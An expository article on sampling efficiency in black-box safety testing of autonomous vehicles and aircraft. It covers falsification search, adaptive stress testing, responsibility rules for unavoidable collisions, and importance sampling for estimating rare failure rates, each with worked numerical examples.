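# Sampling efficiency in black-box safety testing of autonomous systems: how tests find failures and when methods can be compared

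## What a black-box safety test is and how its cost is counted

A black-box safety test puts an autonomous system, such as a robot or vehicle, into chosen situations and records whether it fails. The tester uses only the system's inputs and outputs, not the software or mechanics in between. Regulators often have to test this way because only the maker knows the design. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) also counts a system as a black box when its model is too complex to reason about explicitly. (Cyber-physical systems are machines, such as cars and aircraft, in which software controls something physical.) For example, analysts can prove properties of a small neural network from its weights, but a network with millions or billions of parameters is generally too large for such proofs, so even its developers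 have to test it from the outside.

A failing test proves that the system can fail, but a passing test proves very little, and guaranteeing safety could take a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of passing tests. Each test also uses simulator time or a slot on a test track. Researchers have therefore put much work into choosing test situations that reduce the number of tests needed. The number of tests that a method needs for a given task is its *sampling efficiency* (fewer is better). To compare the efficiency of two methods, researchers must first agree on what they are counting and what the task is.

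### The braking car

*On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its definitions with a car that has automatic emergency braking and follows another car along a straight lane. The following car is the *system under test*. The *state* consists of the gap between the cars and the speed of each car. Weng and colleagues cap the gap because a lead car far ahead poses little danger; in a related case study, they use gaps of 0 to 50 m and speeds of 0 to 25 m/s. The tester drives the lead car, so the tester's *action* at each moment is the lead car's acceleration. The *failure set* contains every state with a gap below zero, which means a rear-end collision.

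A *test case* is a starting state together with the actions that the tester will apply. A *run* is one execution of a test case, recorded as the resulting sequence of states. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, 15 m apart, when the lead car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s², and the follower brakes just as hard but half a second later. The follower travels an extra 10 m because of the delay and stops 5 m behind the lead car. If the starting gap were 8 m, the cars would collide. The tester sees only the recorded gaps and speeds, and doesn't know the delay or the braking force.

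In symbols, the state moves forward one time step at a time:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t); w(t))

Here s is the state, u is the tester's action, and w is everything else that affects the outcome, such as the friction of the road or the follower's acceleration at that instant. Because of w, the same test case can produce two different runs. The function f is the black box, although in this example only the follower's response is hidden. The other parts are known, since the gap changes with the difference between the two speeds and the lead car's speed changes as the tester commands.

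After each run, the tester applies a function c to the recorded states. The literature calls the result the *cost* of the run, though it is a safety score and not an expense. The cost can be a yes or no (whether the cars collided), the smallest gap during the run, or the whole record. A *stopping rule* ends the testing when the list of costs so far meets some condition, such as containing a first collision.

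A *testing method* is then a rule that picks the next test case from the results so far:

(g₁, …, gₘ) → (s₀, u₁, …, uₖ)

The method takes the costs of the first m runs as input and outputs a starting state and k actions. *Random testing*, the usual baseline, is the special case that ignores those costs. Weng and colleagues also require that a method never count the same run twice, because a duplicate adds no information about safety.

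Even this small example has too many possible test cases to run them all, so the tester needs a rule for choosing which few to run. If the tester sets gaps in steps of 1 m and speeds in steps of 1 m/s, there are 34,476 starting states. A choice of nine accelerations every second for ten seconds gives each starting state about 3.5 billion action sequences, for a total of roughly 120 trillion test cases.

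### Three goals, three meanings of "efficient"

The most common goal is to find a failure. Engineers call this *falsification*, because one collision refutes the claim that the car never collides. An efficient falsification method finds a failure in few runs. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) defines sample efficiency as the number of inputs that a tool must generate and simulate before it finds a counterexample. A harder variant, which Corso and colleagues list as a separate task, is to find the failure most likely to occur in real operation.

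A certifying authority may care less about whether the car can crash than about how often it will. That requires a *reference distribution*, meaning the probabilities with which gaps, speeds and lead-car manoeuvres are assumed to occur on real roads. The failure probability is the chance that a test case drawn from this distribution ends in failure:

p = E[1{the run fails}]

The bracket equals 1 for a failing run and 0 otherwise, and E denotes the average over the distribution. An efficient method for this goal estimates p to a set precision in few runs. Even a large number of collisions does not help estimate p unless we know how much traffic they represent.

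The last goal is to map the starting states from which the car is safe and those from which it is not. The most important runs often start near the border between the two, and a method is efficient if it locates that border correctly with few runs.

These goals differ in practice. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model to the runs so far, uses it to predict failures elsewhere, and combines three rules for choosing the next test. To show what each rule contributes, the paper compares the rules alone and together on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions and a known failure rate. Each variant had 90 runs, repeated with five random seeds.

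| Rule for choosing tests (Moss and colleagues) | Runs that failed | Relative error in estimated failure rate | Area classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore where the model is uncertain | 4.4% | 4.4% | 98.0% |
| Refine the predicted failure border | 41.1% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Sample predicted failures | 70.7% | 21.7% | 96.0% |
| All three in turn | 29.8% | 3.6% | 97.8% |

The rule that samples predicted failures produced sixteen times as many failures as exploration did, so a tester who wants failures would pick it. But its estimate of the failure rate had five times the error of exploration's, and it left about twice as much of the map wrong. The border rule did worst on the failure rate, and Moss and colleagues observe that without exploration it can get stuck on a single failure region. This is one toy problem in two dimensions, so the exact ratios mean little, but the results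 show that "more efficient" has no meaning without a stated goal.

### What random testing costs

Random testing gives the figure that any cleverer method has to beat. Let each test case come independently from the reference distribution and fail with probability p, and let E now be the expected number of runs up to the first failure. The tester always spends one run. With probability 1 − p that run passes and the tester is back where they began, so

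E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

For p = 0.00001 that is 100,000 runs. At ten seconds of driving each, they add up to between eleven and twelve days.

This is an average, and the actual number of runs varies widely around it. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. With p = 1/100,000, 37% of testers would have found nothing after 100,000 runs, and 5% would have found nothing after 300,000. The ban on repeated runs lowers the average only slightly. If K of N equally likely test cases fail and the tester never repeats one, the expected number of runs to the first failure is (N + 1)/(K + 1), which is about 91,000 for ten failures among a million cases.

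The other goals take more runs. With n independent runs, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% takes around 100/p runs, or ten million for the same car. Showing that failures are rarer than some limit also takes many runs, even if none fails. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) worked out the test distance using New York's taxis as a benchmark. The taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about three times that distance without such a crash to support a claim that it is at least as safe. Koopman and Wagner call their test lengths optimistic because the calculation assumes that the test miles are representative and that faults arrive independently.

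The value of p depends on both the car and the reference distribution. If the assumed traffic contains more hard braking, the same car has a higher p and random testing finds its first collision sooner. The share of runs that fail under another sampling method is therefore not the failure rate. Moss and colleagues also tested a neural network that detects runways for landing aircraft, and 571 of their 999 runs (57%) failed, but they estimated the failure rate under the assumed flight conditions at 0.58%. At that rate, random testing would take about 172 runs on average to find its first failure and would find about six failures in 999 runs.

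These measures all count runs, which makes sense as long as the runs take up most of a test's resources. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call the number of simulations the primary cost measure in falsification for that reason. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that check such systems, follows the same convention. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2025 round of its falsification track. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, that year's rules give each tool ten repetitions of up to 1,500 simulations, and the reported results are the number of repetitions that found a failure and the average number of simulations this took, rather than elapsed time. Random testing of a car with a collision probability of p = 0.00001 per run would find a collision in about 1.5% of such repetitions.

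Both numbers are necessary because a ranking by mean simulations alone would not show where a tool found no failure. In the 2024 results that *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reproduces, a tool named FReaK needed very few simulations wherever it succeeded, but it found no failure on two benchmark problems where a slower tool, DTFal, found one.

Time can matter as well as the number of simulations. A method that computes for a minute before each one-second simulation can look efficient if only simulations are counted, even though it is slow. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) compares the same tools twice, once with a budget of 50 trials and once with a budget of ten minutes.

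### Methods that reach the same cases, and methods that do not

A comparison by number of runs also presumes that both methods can finish. Whether they can depends on how they differ.

*Same-coverage methods* can reach the same test cases but take them in different orders or with different probabilities. Weng and colleagues call this a Type-I difference. For example, two testers of the braking car can both set any gap up to 50 m, any pair of speeds and any lead-car acceleration from −6 to +2 m/s². One draws these values uniformly, and the other draws short gaps and hard braking ten times as often as the rest.

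*Different-coverage methods* differ in the actions the tester can take or in its *testing policies*, which are rules for choosing an action based on the current state. This is a Type-II difference. For example, one method may let the tester's lead car brake at up to 6 m/s², while another limits it to 3 m/s².

Same-coverage methods can always reach the same stopping condition. Digital equipment has finite precision, so the number of test cases is finite. If a method gives a case some probability q above zero at every draw, the chance of still having missed it after n draws is (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. The same holds for every other case, so in the long run both testers will run them all. If the car can collide, both will record a collision, and they will differ only in how many runs each needs first. (Weng and colleagues argue that even this difference vanishes when averaged over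 everything an unknown system might do.) Stopping rules about proportions need more care because the raw share of failing runs depends on how a tester samples, as the runway detector showed. The two testers would settle on different shares unless they weighted their results or worked through every case.

The guarantee does not hold when the two testers have different coverage. Suppose the follower avoids a collision from every starting state in the test when the lead car brakes at 4 m/s² or less, and collides only when the braking is harder. The tester with the 3 m/s² limit will never record a collision, so under the rule "stop at the first collision" it will never stop and will appear infinitely inefficient. Under the rule "stop when the observed failure share has settled", the same tester finishes early with a share of zero and appears to be the more efficient one. Neither result measures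 efficiency, because the two testers expose the car to different braking. For such pairs, Weng and colleagues compare almost-safe sets instead of counting runs. A tester's almost-safe set contains the starting states from which the car nearly always stays safe against that tester.

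## The case for steering tests towards failures

A run that passes can still be a near miss, and advocates of search argue that random testing ignores this information. Suppose the braking car stops 5 m behind the lead car. A random tester records a pass and chooses the next case without using the result, whereas a tester who searches uses the distance to decide what to try next. If a higher speed then leaves only 3 m, collisions probably occur at even higher speeds, so the next run should test one.

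Steering tests towards failures can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. A lock with five ten-digit dials has 100,000 combinations. Someone who learns only whether the lock has opened needs about 50,000 tries on average, while someone who hears a click whenever a dial reaches its right digit needs at most 50. Near misses can give testers similar feedback, provided that similar test cases lead to similar runs. Physics often ensures this, since a car that starts 1 m closer to the car ahead usually stops about 1 m closer to it.

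Research on automated driving relies heavily on search. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a car maker and selected 16 papers on testing driving systems built as a single trained model. All 16 aim to generate critical scenarios, eight through search under constraints and four through reinforcement learning.

### Turning pass or fail into a score

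In the general method described by Corso and colleagues, the cost function c must return a number rather than a yes or no, and a run fails exactly when that number falls below a threshold. Finding a failure then becomes a minimisation problem. For collisions, the cost is usually the smallest gap, known as the *miss distance*.

Engineers often write safety rules about several quantities in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. The rule for the braking car is "always (gap > 0)". A run's *robustness* is the margin by which it satisfies the formula, and is negative if the run violates it. The tester computes robustness starting with the innermost parts of the formula. The margin of "gap > 0" is the gap itself. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger and "not" flips the sign. "Always" takes the smallest margin over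 time, and "eventually" takes the largest. For the braking car, the result is again the smallest gap.

Corso and colleagues also give a rule for aircraft, which must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Its robustness is

ρ = min over t of max(h(t) − 500, v(t) − 100)

where h and v are the horizontal and vertical separation in feet. If two aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet vertically at the worst moment, ρ is the larger of −50 and 30, so the run passed by 30 feet.

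This score can also hide information. At a separation of 3,000 feet horizontally and 50 feet vertically, ρ is 2,500, so a tester who watches only ρ can't tell that vertical separation has been lost. Corso and colleagues note that quantities with large values can dominate the robustness in this way. Rescaling the quantities helps, but the tester may not know their ranges in advance.

### A search by hand

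Suppose a tester fixes the starting gap at 15 m and has the lead car brake to a stop at 6 m/s². As before, the follower brakes just as hard half a second later, but the tester doesn't know this. The tester chooses each car's starting speed from the whole numbers between 0 and 25 m/s. The two speeds can differ by at most 1 m/s, because cars in steady traffic drive at similar speeds. That leaves 76 test cases.

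The search rule is simple: change the speeds, keep the change if the smallest gap shrinks, and otherwise try the opposite change.

| Run | Follower | Lead car | Smallest gap | Why the tester chose this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 5.0 m | Arbitrary start |
| 2 | 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 7.5 m | Try lower speeds |
| 3 | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 2.5 m | Lower speeds were safer, so go the other way |
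| 4 | 25 m/s | 24 m/s | Collision | Speeds are at their limit, so slow only the lead car |

Slowing the lead car by 1 m/s shortens its stopping distance by about 4 m, which is more than the 2.5 m that remained. With a pass/fail rule, runs 1 to 3 would all have returned "pass", and the tester would have had no reason to prefer 25 m/s to 15 m/s. Only three of the 76 cases end in a collision, so random testing without repeats would take about 19 runs on average to find the first one. The example is simple because the score falls steadily towards the collisions. A tester who could only change both speeds together would have got stuck at 2.5 m.

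### Optimisation, trees and reinforcement learning

Optimisation methods treat the whole test case as a list of numbers and adjust it to lower the score. They differ mainly in how they avoid getting stuck. *Simulated annealing* sometimes accepts a worse case, with probability

exp(−β × increase in score)

where β is a setting that controls how strict the search is. With β = 1 per metre, a tester would have moved on from run 1 to run 2, which was 2.5 m worse, with a probability of 8%. *Evolutionary* methods keep a population of test cases, combine the most dangerous ones and randomly change some of their values. They come with no guarantee of convergence, but Corso and colleagues report that they can work well when there are very many inputs.

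*Bayesian optimisation*, which Moss and colleagues use, fits a statistical model to earlier runs. The model predicts the score of every untried case and how uncertain each prediction is. A common rule is to run the case with the largest expected improvement on the best score so far. After the first three runs in the table, the predictions would be fairly certain for equal speeds and uncertain for unequal ones, which is a reason to try unequal speeds. The method suits computationally demanding or noisy simulations, but the usual models become hard to use with many inputs or many runs.

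All of these methods can work with a simulator that returns only a score. But they search over complete action sequences, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Tree methods build the sequence of actions piece by piece. The best known is the *rapidly exploring random tree*, which researchers borrowed from robot path planning. The tester picks a random target state, such as a 3 m gap with both cars at 20 m/s, and finds the closest state in the tree. From there the tester tries an action that should lead towards the target, and adds the resulting state to the tree. Many test cases can then share the same first actions.

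This requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and a sensible measure of distance between states. A 1 m difference in gap and a 1 m/s difference in speed are hard to compare, and a state that looks close may be impossible to reach. Corso and colleagues describe a variant that grows the tree backwards from collisions. It improved the search for rare failures of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, but it needed more computation.

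With *reinforcement learning*, the tester trains a testing policy for the lead car by trial and error. Actions that lead to lower safety scores earn a higher reward, so the policy learns to take them more often. The policy can cope with long runs and with chance events during a run, because it reacts to the current state instead of storing a complete plan. However, training can take many runs, which reduces sampling efficiency, and Corso and colleagues call the procedures complex and sometimes brittle.

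### Adaptive stress testing

The methods so far look for any failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, argue that this is too easy a goal in many settings, because a sufficiently hostile environment can nearly always cause a crash. They look for the *most likely* failure. In the notation of the braking car, they want the action sequence that maximises

p(u₀ | s₀) × p(u₁ | s₁) × … × p(uₖ | sₖ)

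among all sequences that end in a failure. Here p(u | s) is the probability that the lead car would take action u in state s in real traffic.

A learning algorithm then chooses the actions and collects a reward at every step:

- At each step before the end, the reward is log p(u | s).
- If the run ends in a failure, the final reward is a constant R_E, which is zero or positive.
- If the run ends without a failure, the final reward is −d, where d is the miss distance.

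The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, the kind of objective reinforcement learning maximises. Suppose the lead car can cause a collision through two seconds of emergency braking, with probability 0.01 for each second, or five seconds of moderate braking, with probability 0.2 for each second. The log terms add up to −9.2 for emergency braking and −8.0 for moderate braking. The moderate sequence has the higher sum because it is about three times as likely (0.00032 against 0.0001).

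The constant R_E is the reward for reaching a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) notes that researchers generally set it to zero, so a failing run only avoids the penalty given to runs that don't fail. The term −d indicates how close a run came to failure. Lee and colleagues allow a large negative constant in its place when no distance is available, but the algorithm then can't distinguish near misses from safe runs.

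If these terms are badly scaled, a passing run can score higher than a failure. For example, if R_E is zero, a run of ordinary driving with log terms totalling −2 that ends 1 m short of a collision scores −3, which is higher than either collision above. Lee and colleagues therefore require R_E to exceed −d by enough that any failure scores higher than any pass. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses a more general reward with a separate constant penalty for every run without a failure, so the distance term only has to rank the passing runs.

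Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. They received the prototypes as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so they couldn't save a situation and return to it. Instead of choosing actions directly, they chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the tester can return to any moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

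To choose among the seeds, they used *Monte Carlo tree search*. At each point in the tree, the algorithm either draws a new seed or picks the known one with the highest value of

Q + c√(log N / n)

where Q is the average reward after this seed, n is how often the algorithm has tried it, N is the number of visits to this point and c sets the weight on exploration. Take c = 2 and N = 11. A seed with ten tries and an average of −6 gets −5.0. A seed with one try and an average of −7 gets −3.9, so the algorithm tries the less familiar seed despite its worse average. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point, finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the path.

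Testers can use different learning algorithms to steer tests towards likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network, was more efficient than Monte Carlo tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. Both methods find examples of likely failures but don't estimate the failure rate, for which testers use importance sampling.

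### What recent systems have found

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of Baidu Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system. The method uses the software's code to find which driving situations can follow one another, so it isn't purely black-box. The researchers built 712 starting scenarios from 30 such transitions and a set of manoeuvres by one other car. An evolutionary search then changed the other car's position, speed and manoeuvre. The search scored each scenario by combining the average distance between the cars with the tested car's average distance from the lane centre and average angle to the lane.

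SafePlanner found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests, including collisions, getting stuck and failing to complete a manoeuvre. Kim and colleagues traced them to 15 root causes, 14 previously unknown. They patched four of the causes, and the problems these had produced disappeared.

One root cause resembles the braking-car example. Apollo reliably detected a stopped car about 20 m ahead and could in theory have stopped in around 6.5 m, but its path optimisation prevented full braking and it hit the car. Near misses offer little help in finding another root cause. Apollo would not change lanes because it measured 3.88 m between the lane centres, above its 3.80 m limit. Distances to other cars don't indicate how close a test is to such a limit, so they can't guide a search towards it.

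Kim and colleagues also ran SafePlanner and three reduced versions for nine hours each. Random testing found four distinct bugs, and the full system found ten. The version with evolutionary search but random starting scenarios found seven, as did the version with constructed scenarios but no evolutionary search. Steering by evolutionary search therefore added three bugs with either kind of starting scenario, and using knowledge of the code to construct the scenarios added three with or without the search. The paper reports one count per version and no spread over repeated trials, so a difference of three could be partly due to chance.

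The drop from 520 behaviours to 15 causes also shows why raw failure counts can overstate how much a search has found, since a search can hit the same weak spot repeatedly. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports both total and distinct collisions for Apollo. Its tool, EVITA, caused 53 collisions, while a rival tool, DoppelTest, caused 30. The relative gap was wider for distinct collisions, at 14 to 4.

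Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined search with a language model. The language model uses traffic rules and accident types to generate a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck. An optimiser then adjusts the paths of nearby cars to block the tested car's view and escape routes. Across three driving models and 800 scenarios per method, 82% of runs with their method ended in a collision, compared with 75% for the best earlier method. Liu and colleagues highlight an advantage of 32 percentage points, but this is over the average of five earlier methods.

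Searching for failures is also possible with real vehicles. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test site that mixes physical and simulated traffic, including a remotely controlled vehicle with a foam body. When the tested car handles the traffic well, an algorithm makes the surrounding cars drive more aggressively.

### Collisions that no driver could avoid

A method that leaves a car no way to avoid a collision will eventually produce crashes from which we learn nothing about the car. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. A search that counts every collision as a success treats this crash the same as one caused by a braking fault.

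A likelihood term in the search objective steers the search towards more ordinary failures. Drivers rarely swerve into oncoming traffic, for example, so log p(u | s), the log-probability of action u in state s, is very low for that action. The failures found this way are more relevant, but the term requires a trustworthy model of traffic, and the search can still find likely collisions that the system under test could not have avoided.

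Another reply is to limit what the tester may do. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, count a movement as infeasible if the attacking car accelerates or brakes at more than 7 m/s², corners at more than 3 m/s² or changes its acceleration too abruptly. Kim and colleagues start the test with the other car at a safe distance and speed. Such limits remove physically impossible attacks, but the tested car may still be unable to avoid a crash.

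Responsibility rules address the tested car's conduct directly. The simplest look at who hit whom. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) blames the tested car if it drives into something ahead of it, but not if it was standing still or another car hit it from behind. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) looks at the two seconds before impact. It calls a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had 5 m of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than

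v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m

which is its stopping distance with firm braking plus a margin. The paper calls the resulting share of avoidable collisions only weak evidence of a fault that engineers could correct.

These rules can disagree about the same crash. In run 4 of the hand search, the follower drove into the car ahead, so it is at fault under the who-hit-whom rule. But two seconds before impact, it was travelling at about 16 m/s with 8 m of clear road and needed 22 m to stop. Under the stopping-distance rule, the crash was therefore unavoidable unless there was room to swerve. A follower that reacted in 0.4 seconds instead of 0.5 would have stopped 0.9 m short. The tester's setup also matters, because it put the car only 15 m behind another at 25 m/s, a gap of 0.6 seconds, and a cautious car might never have followed that closely.

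Xiao and colleagues count a collision against the tested car only if a reference driver would have avoided it. To check this, they replay the scenario with the attacking car's path unchanged and replace the tested car's response with that of a "careful and competent driver", a standard from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. They applied this check to their own method, CARS, and to three others on scenarios from a dataset of urban driving.

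| Method (Xiao and colleagues) | Collisions the reference driver avoids | Time steps with infeasible movement |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.39% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.08% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

Differences in the share of collisions that are avoidable can reverse a ranking of methods by sampling efficiency. Suppose one method causes a collision every 10 runs and 7.3% of its collisions are avoidable, while another causes one every 50 runs and 88.7% are avoidable. The first method needs about 137 runs to find each avoidable collision, and the second needs about 56.

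The result for CARS depends on which reference driver is used. The share of collisions judged avoidable was 80% with a Japanese driver model and 97% with a set of formal safety distances called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. 74% were avoidable under all three standards. On German roundabouts, the share under the main standard fell to 57.5%. The reference drivers can brake but not steer, so a collision avoidable only by steering counts as unavoidable.

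Xiao and colleagues describe their search as aiming for attributable collisions, but the formula in their main text rewards approaching and hitting the tested car and has no term for responsibility. They use the reference driver when they check the finished run. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) adds the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules to the reward so that the search favours collisions in which the tested car behaved improperly beforehand.

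Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version of adaptive stress testing, which needs no model of a good driver. It runs two systems in parallel and rewards failures that occur in one but not the other. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older collision avoidance system. If TCAS survives a hostile encounter in which ACAS X crashes, the crash was avoidable. However, the method misses faults common to both systems.

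## The case for oversampling dangerous cases to estimate rare failure rates

The search by hand found a collision in four runs, but it doesn't show how often such collisions would happen on real roads. Random testing can estimate that rate, but for a car that fails once in 100,000 runs, it takes about ten million runs to get within 10%. *Importance sampling* can estimate the rate just as accurately with far fewer runs. The tester draws dangerous cases much more often than they occur in traffic, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the oversampling.

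Advocates of oversampling dangerous cases say that, for a specified system and reference distribution, it lets testers estimate the failure rate just as precisely with fewer runs.

### Weighting each failure

Let p(x) be the probability of test case x under the reference distribution, and let F(x) be 1 if the case fails and 0 if it passes. (On its own, p still means the failure rate.) The failure rate is the total probability of all failing cases:

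p = Σ p(x) F(x)

The tester draws cases from a different distribution q, known as the *proposal*. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

The right-hand side is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] F(x) over cases drawn from q. The tester can therefore draw n cases from q, give each failure the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), count each pass as zero and divide the total by n:

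estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ)

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated tests equals p. This holds only if q gives some probability to every failure that can occur in operation (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). If q leaves out a kind of failure, the estimate is too low on average.

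Suppose the lead car brakes hard in one encounter out of 1,000. The following car collides in 1% of those encounters and never otherwise, so the failure rate is 0.00001. A tester makes the lead car brake hard in half of all runs, which gives each hard-braking run a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 runs, about 500 include hard braking and about five end in a collision. The estimate is 5 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true rate. With random testing, 1,000 runs would include hard braking about once and would have a 99% chance of producing no collisions.

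### From ten million runs to 900

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single test. How far depends on its variance:

variance = (1/n) × (average of w(x)² F(x) under q − p²)

Because q(x) w(x)² equals p(x) w(x), the first term in the bracket is p × w̄, where w̄ is the average weight of the failures that would occur in real operation. Dividing by p² gives the square of the relative standard error:

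(relative standard error)² = (w̄/p − 1)/n

In random testing every weight is 1, and for p = 0.00001 the formula gives the ten million runs mentioned earlier.

Suppose that one run in ten fails under q and that all failures have the same weight. That weight must be 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001 for the estimate to equal the true failure rate on average. Then w̄/p is 10, and a relative error of 10% takes (10 − 1)/0.1² = 900 runs. At ten seconds of driving per run, the test takes two and a half hours instead of more than three years.

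The reduction in runs depends on failures having similar weights as well as being common under q. Suppose that 1% of real failures happen because a truck ahead sheds its load, and that q samples lost loads only as often as they occur in traffic. These failures have a weight of 1, which raises w̄ from 0.0001 to about 0.01 and the required number of runs from 900 to about 100,000. Most tests of 900 runs would include no such failure and would underestimate the failure rate by about 1%. But in about one test out of 11,000, a lost load would cause a collision and raise the estimate to more than 100 times the true rate.

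### Building the proposal

The ideal proposal is the reference distribution restricted to failures:

q*(x) = p(x) F(x)/p

Under q*, every run fails and every weight equals p, so a single run would give the exact failure rate. But to write down q*, the tester would have to know which cases fail and their total probability, which is the failure rate the test is supposed to measure. Practical methods use earlier runs to approximate q*.

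The *cross-entropy method* starts with a distribution close to the reference distribution and shifts it towards dangerous cases over several rounds. As Corso and colleagues describe it, the tester first picks a family of distributions with adjustable settings, such as mean and spread. In each round, the tester draws runs from the current q, keeps the most dangerous 1% to 20%, and refits q to those runs, weighting each by p(x)/q(x). The threshold for "dangerous" gets stricter each round until it reaches actual failure.

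Take a drone that crashes whenever a gust of wind exceeds 23 m/s. Gust speeds follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 m/s, so the failure rate is e^(−23/2), or about 0.00001. The tester knows how gusts are distributed but not where the limit lies, and judges danger by how far the wind pushes the drone off course. With the worst 10% of runs kept and enough runs per round to even out chance, the method proceeds like this:

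| Round | Mean gust drawn | Gusts in the runs kept | Mean for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 m/s | above 4.6 m/s | 6.6 m/s |
| 2 | 6.6 m/s | above 15.2 m/s | 17.2 m/s |
| 3 | 17.2 m/s | above 23.0 m/s (all crashes) | 25.0 m/s |

In round 3, 26% of runs crash, so the tester keeps all the crashes instead of the worst 10%. With the final mean of 25 m/s, 40% of runs crash, and reaching a 10% error takes about 1,500 runs. That is more than the 900 calculated earlier, even though failures are four times as common, because the crashes now have different weights. The weight falls from about 0.0003 for a crash in a 23 m/s gust to about 0.00001 for one in a 30 m/s gust. Many of the crashes happen in winds so rare that they add almost nothing to the estimate. The three rounds use another 1,000 runs each, which brings the total to about 4,500, still a tiny fraction of ten million.

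*Multilevel splitting*, which needs no formula for q, divides a rare failure into a chain of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. A failure rate of 0.00001 could be split into five steps with a probability of 10% each. At each step, the tester keeps the runs that came closest to failure, copies them with small random changes, and sets a stricter threshold. If the runs at each step were independent, getting the error down to 10% would take 4,500 runs per step, or 22,500 in total. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that they already use such techniques, but that scenarios with many variables are a key limitation.

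Testers can also train a *surrogate model* on earlier runs to predict which cases will fail, and sample those cases more often. The model usually needs several failures to learn from, which are hard to get from a safe system. As one solution, Corso and colleagues describe training the model on earlier versions of the same system, which fail more often but in related ways.

If chance events mean that a test case fails only some of the time, the best proposal, according to Corso and colleagues, is proportional to p(x) times the square root of the case's failure probability. For example, if two cases are equally common in traffic and fail 64% and 1% of the time, the tester should run the first eight times as often as the second, not 64 times.

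Moss and colleagues estimate failure rates using a surrogate model, with a fixed set of points as the proposal distribution. This gives lower variance than drawing points uniformly at random, but may not scale to many dimensions. For systems that behave randomly, they divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, and the estimate approaches the true rate as the number of runs grows.

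### Changing traffic at the critical moment

A drive through traffic consists of many small decisions by many cars, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step:

w = [p(u₀ | s₀)/q(u₀ | s₀)] × [p(u₁ | s₁)/q(u₁ | s₁)] × …

Small changes at every step multiply into extreme weights. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000, and a ratio of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.00003. Proposals for long runs therefore work best if they leave most steps unchanged.

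Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) based their method on this idea in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They start from a simulation of ordinary traffic, where they say demonstrating that a car is safe would take hundreds of millions of miles. They then make "sparse but adversarial adjustments" to the behaviour of the surrounding cars and report that this greatly reduces the required miles without biasing the result.

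Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, set out a recent version of the method. At every time step, the simulator calculates a *criticality* for each action that each surrounding car could take:

criticality = probability of the action in normal traffic × probability that it leads to a crash

A car's criticality is the sum over its possible actions. If no car has a criticality above zero, traffic continues as normal. Otherwise, the simulator picks the car with the highest criticality and makes its dangerous actions more likely. The other cars drive normally, and each contributes a ratio of 1 to the weight.

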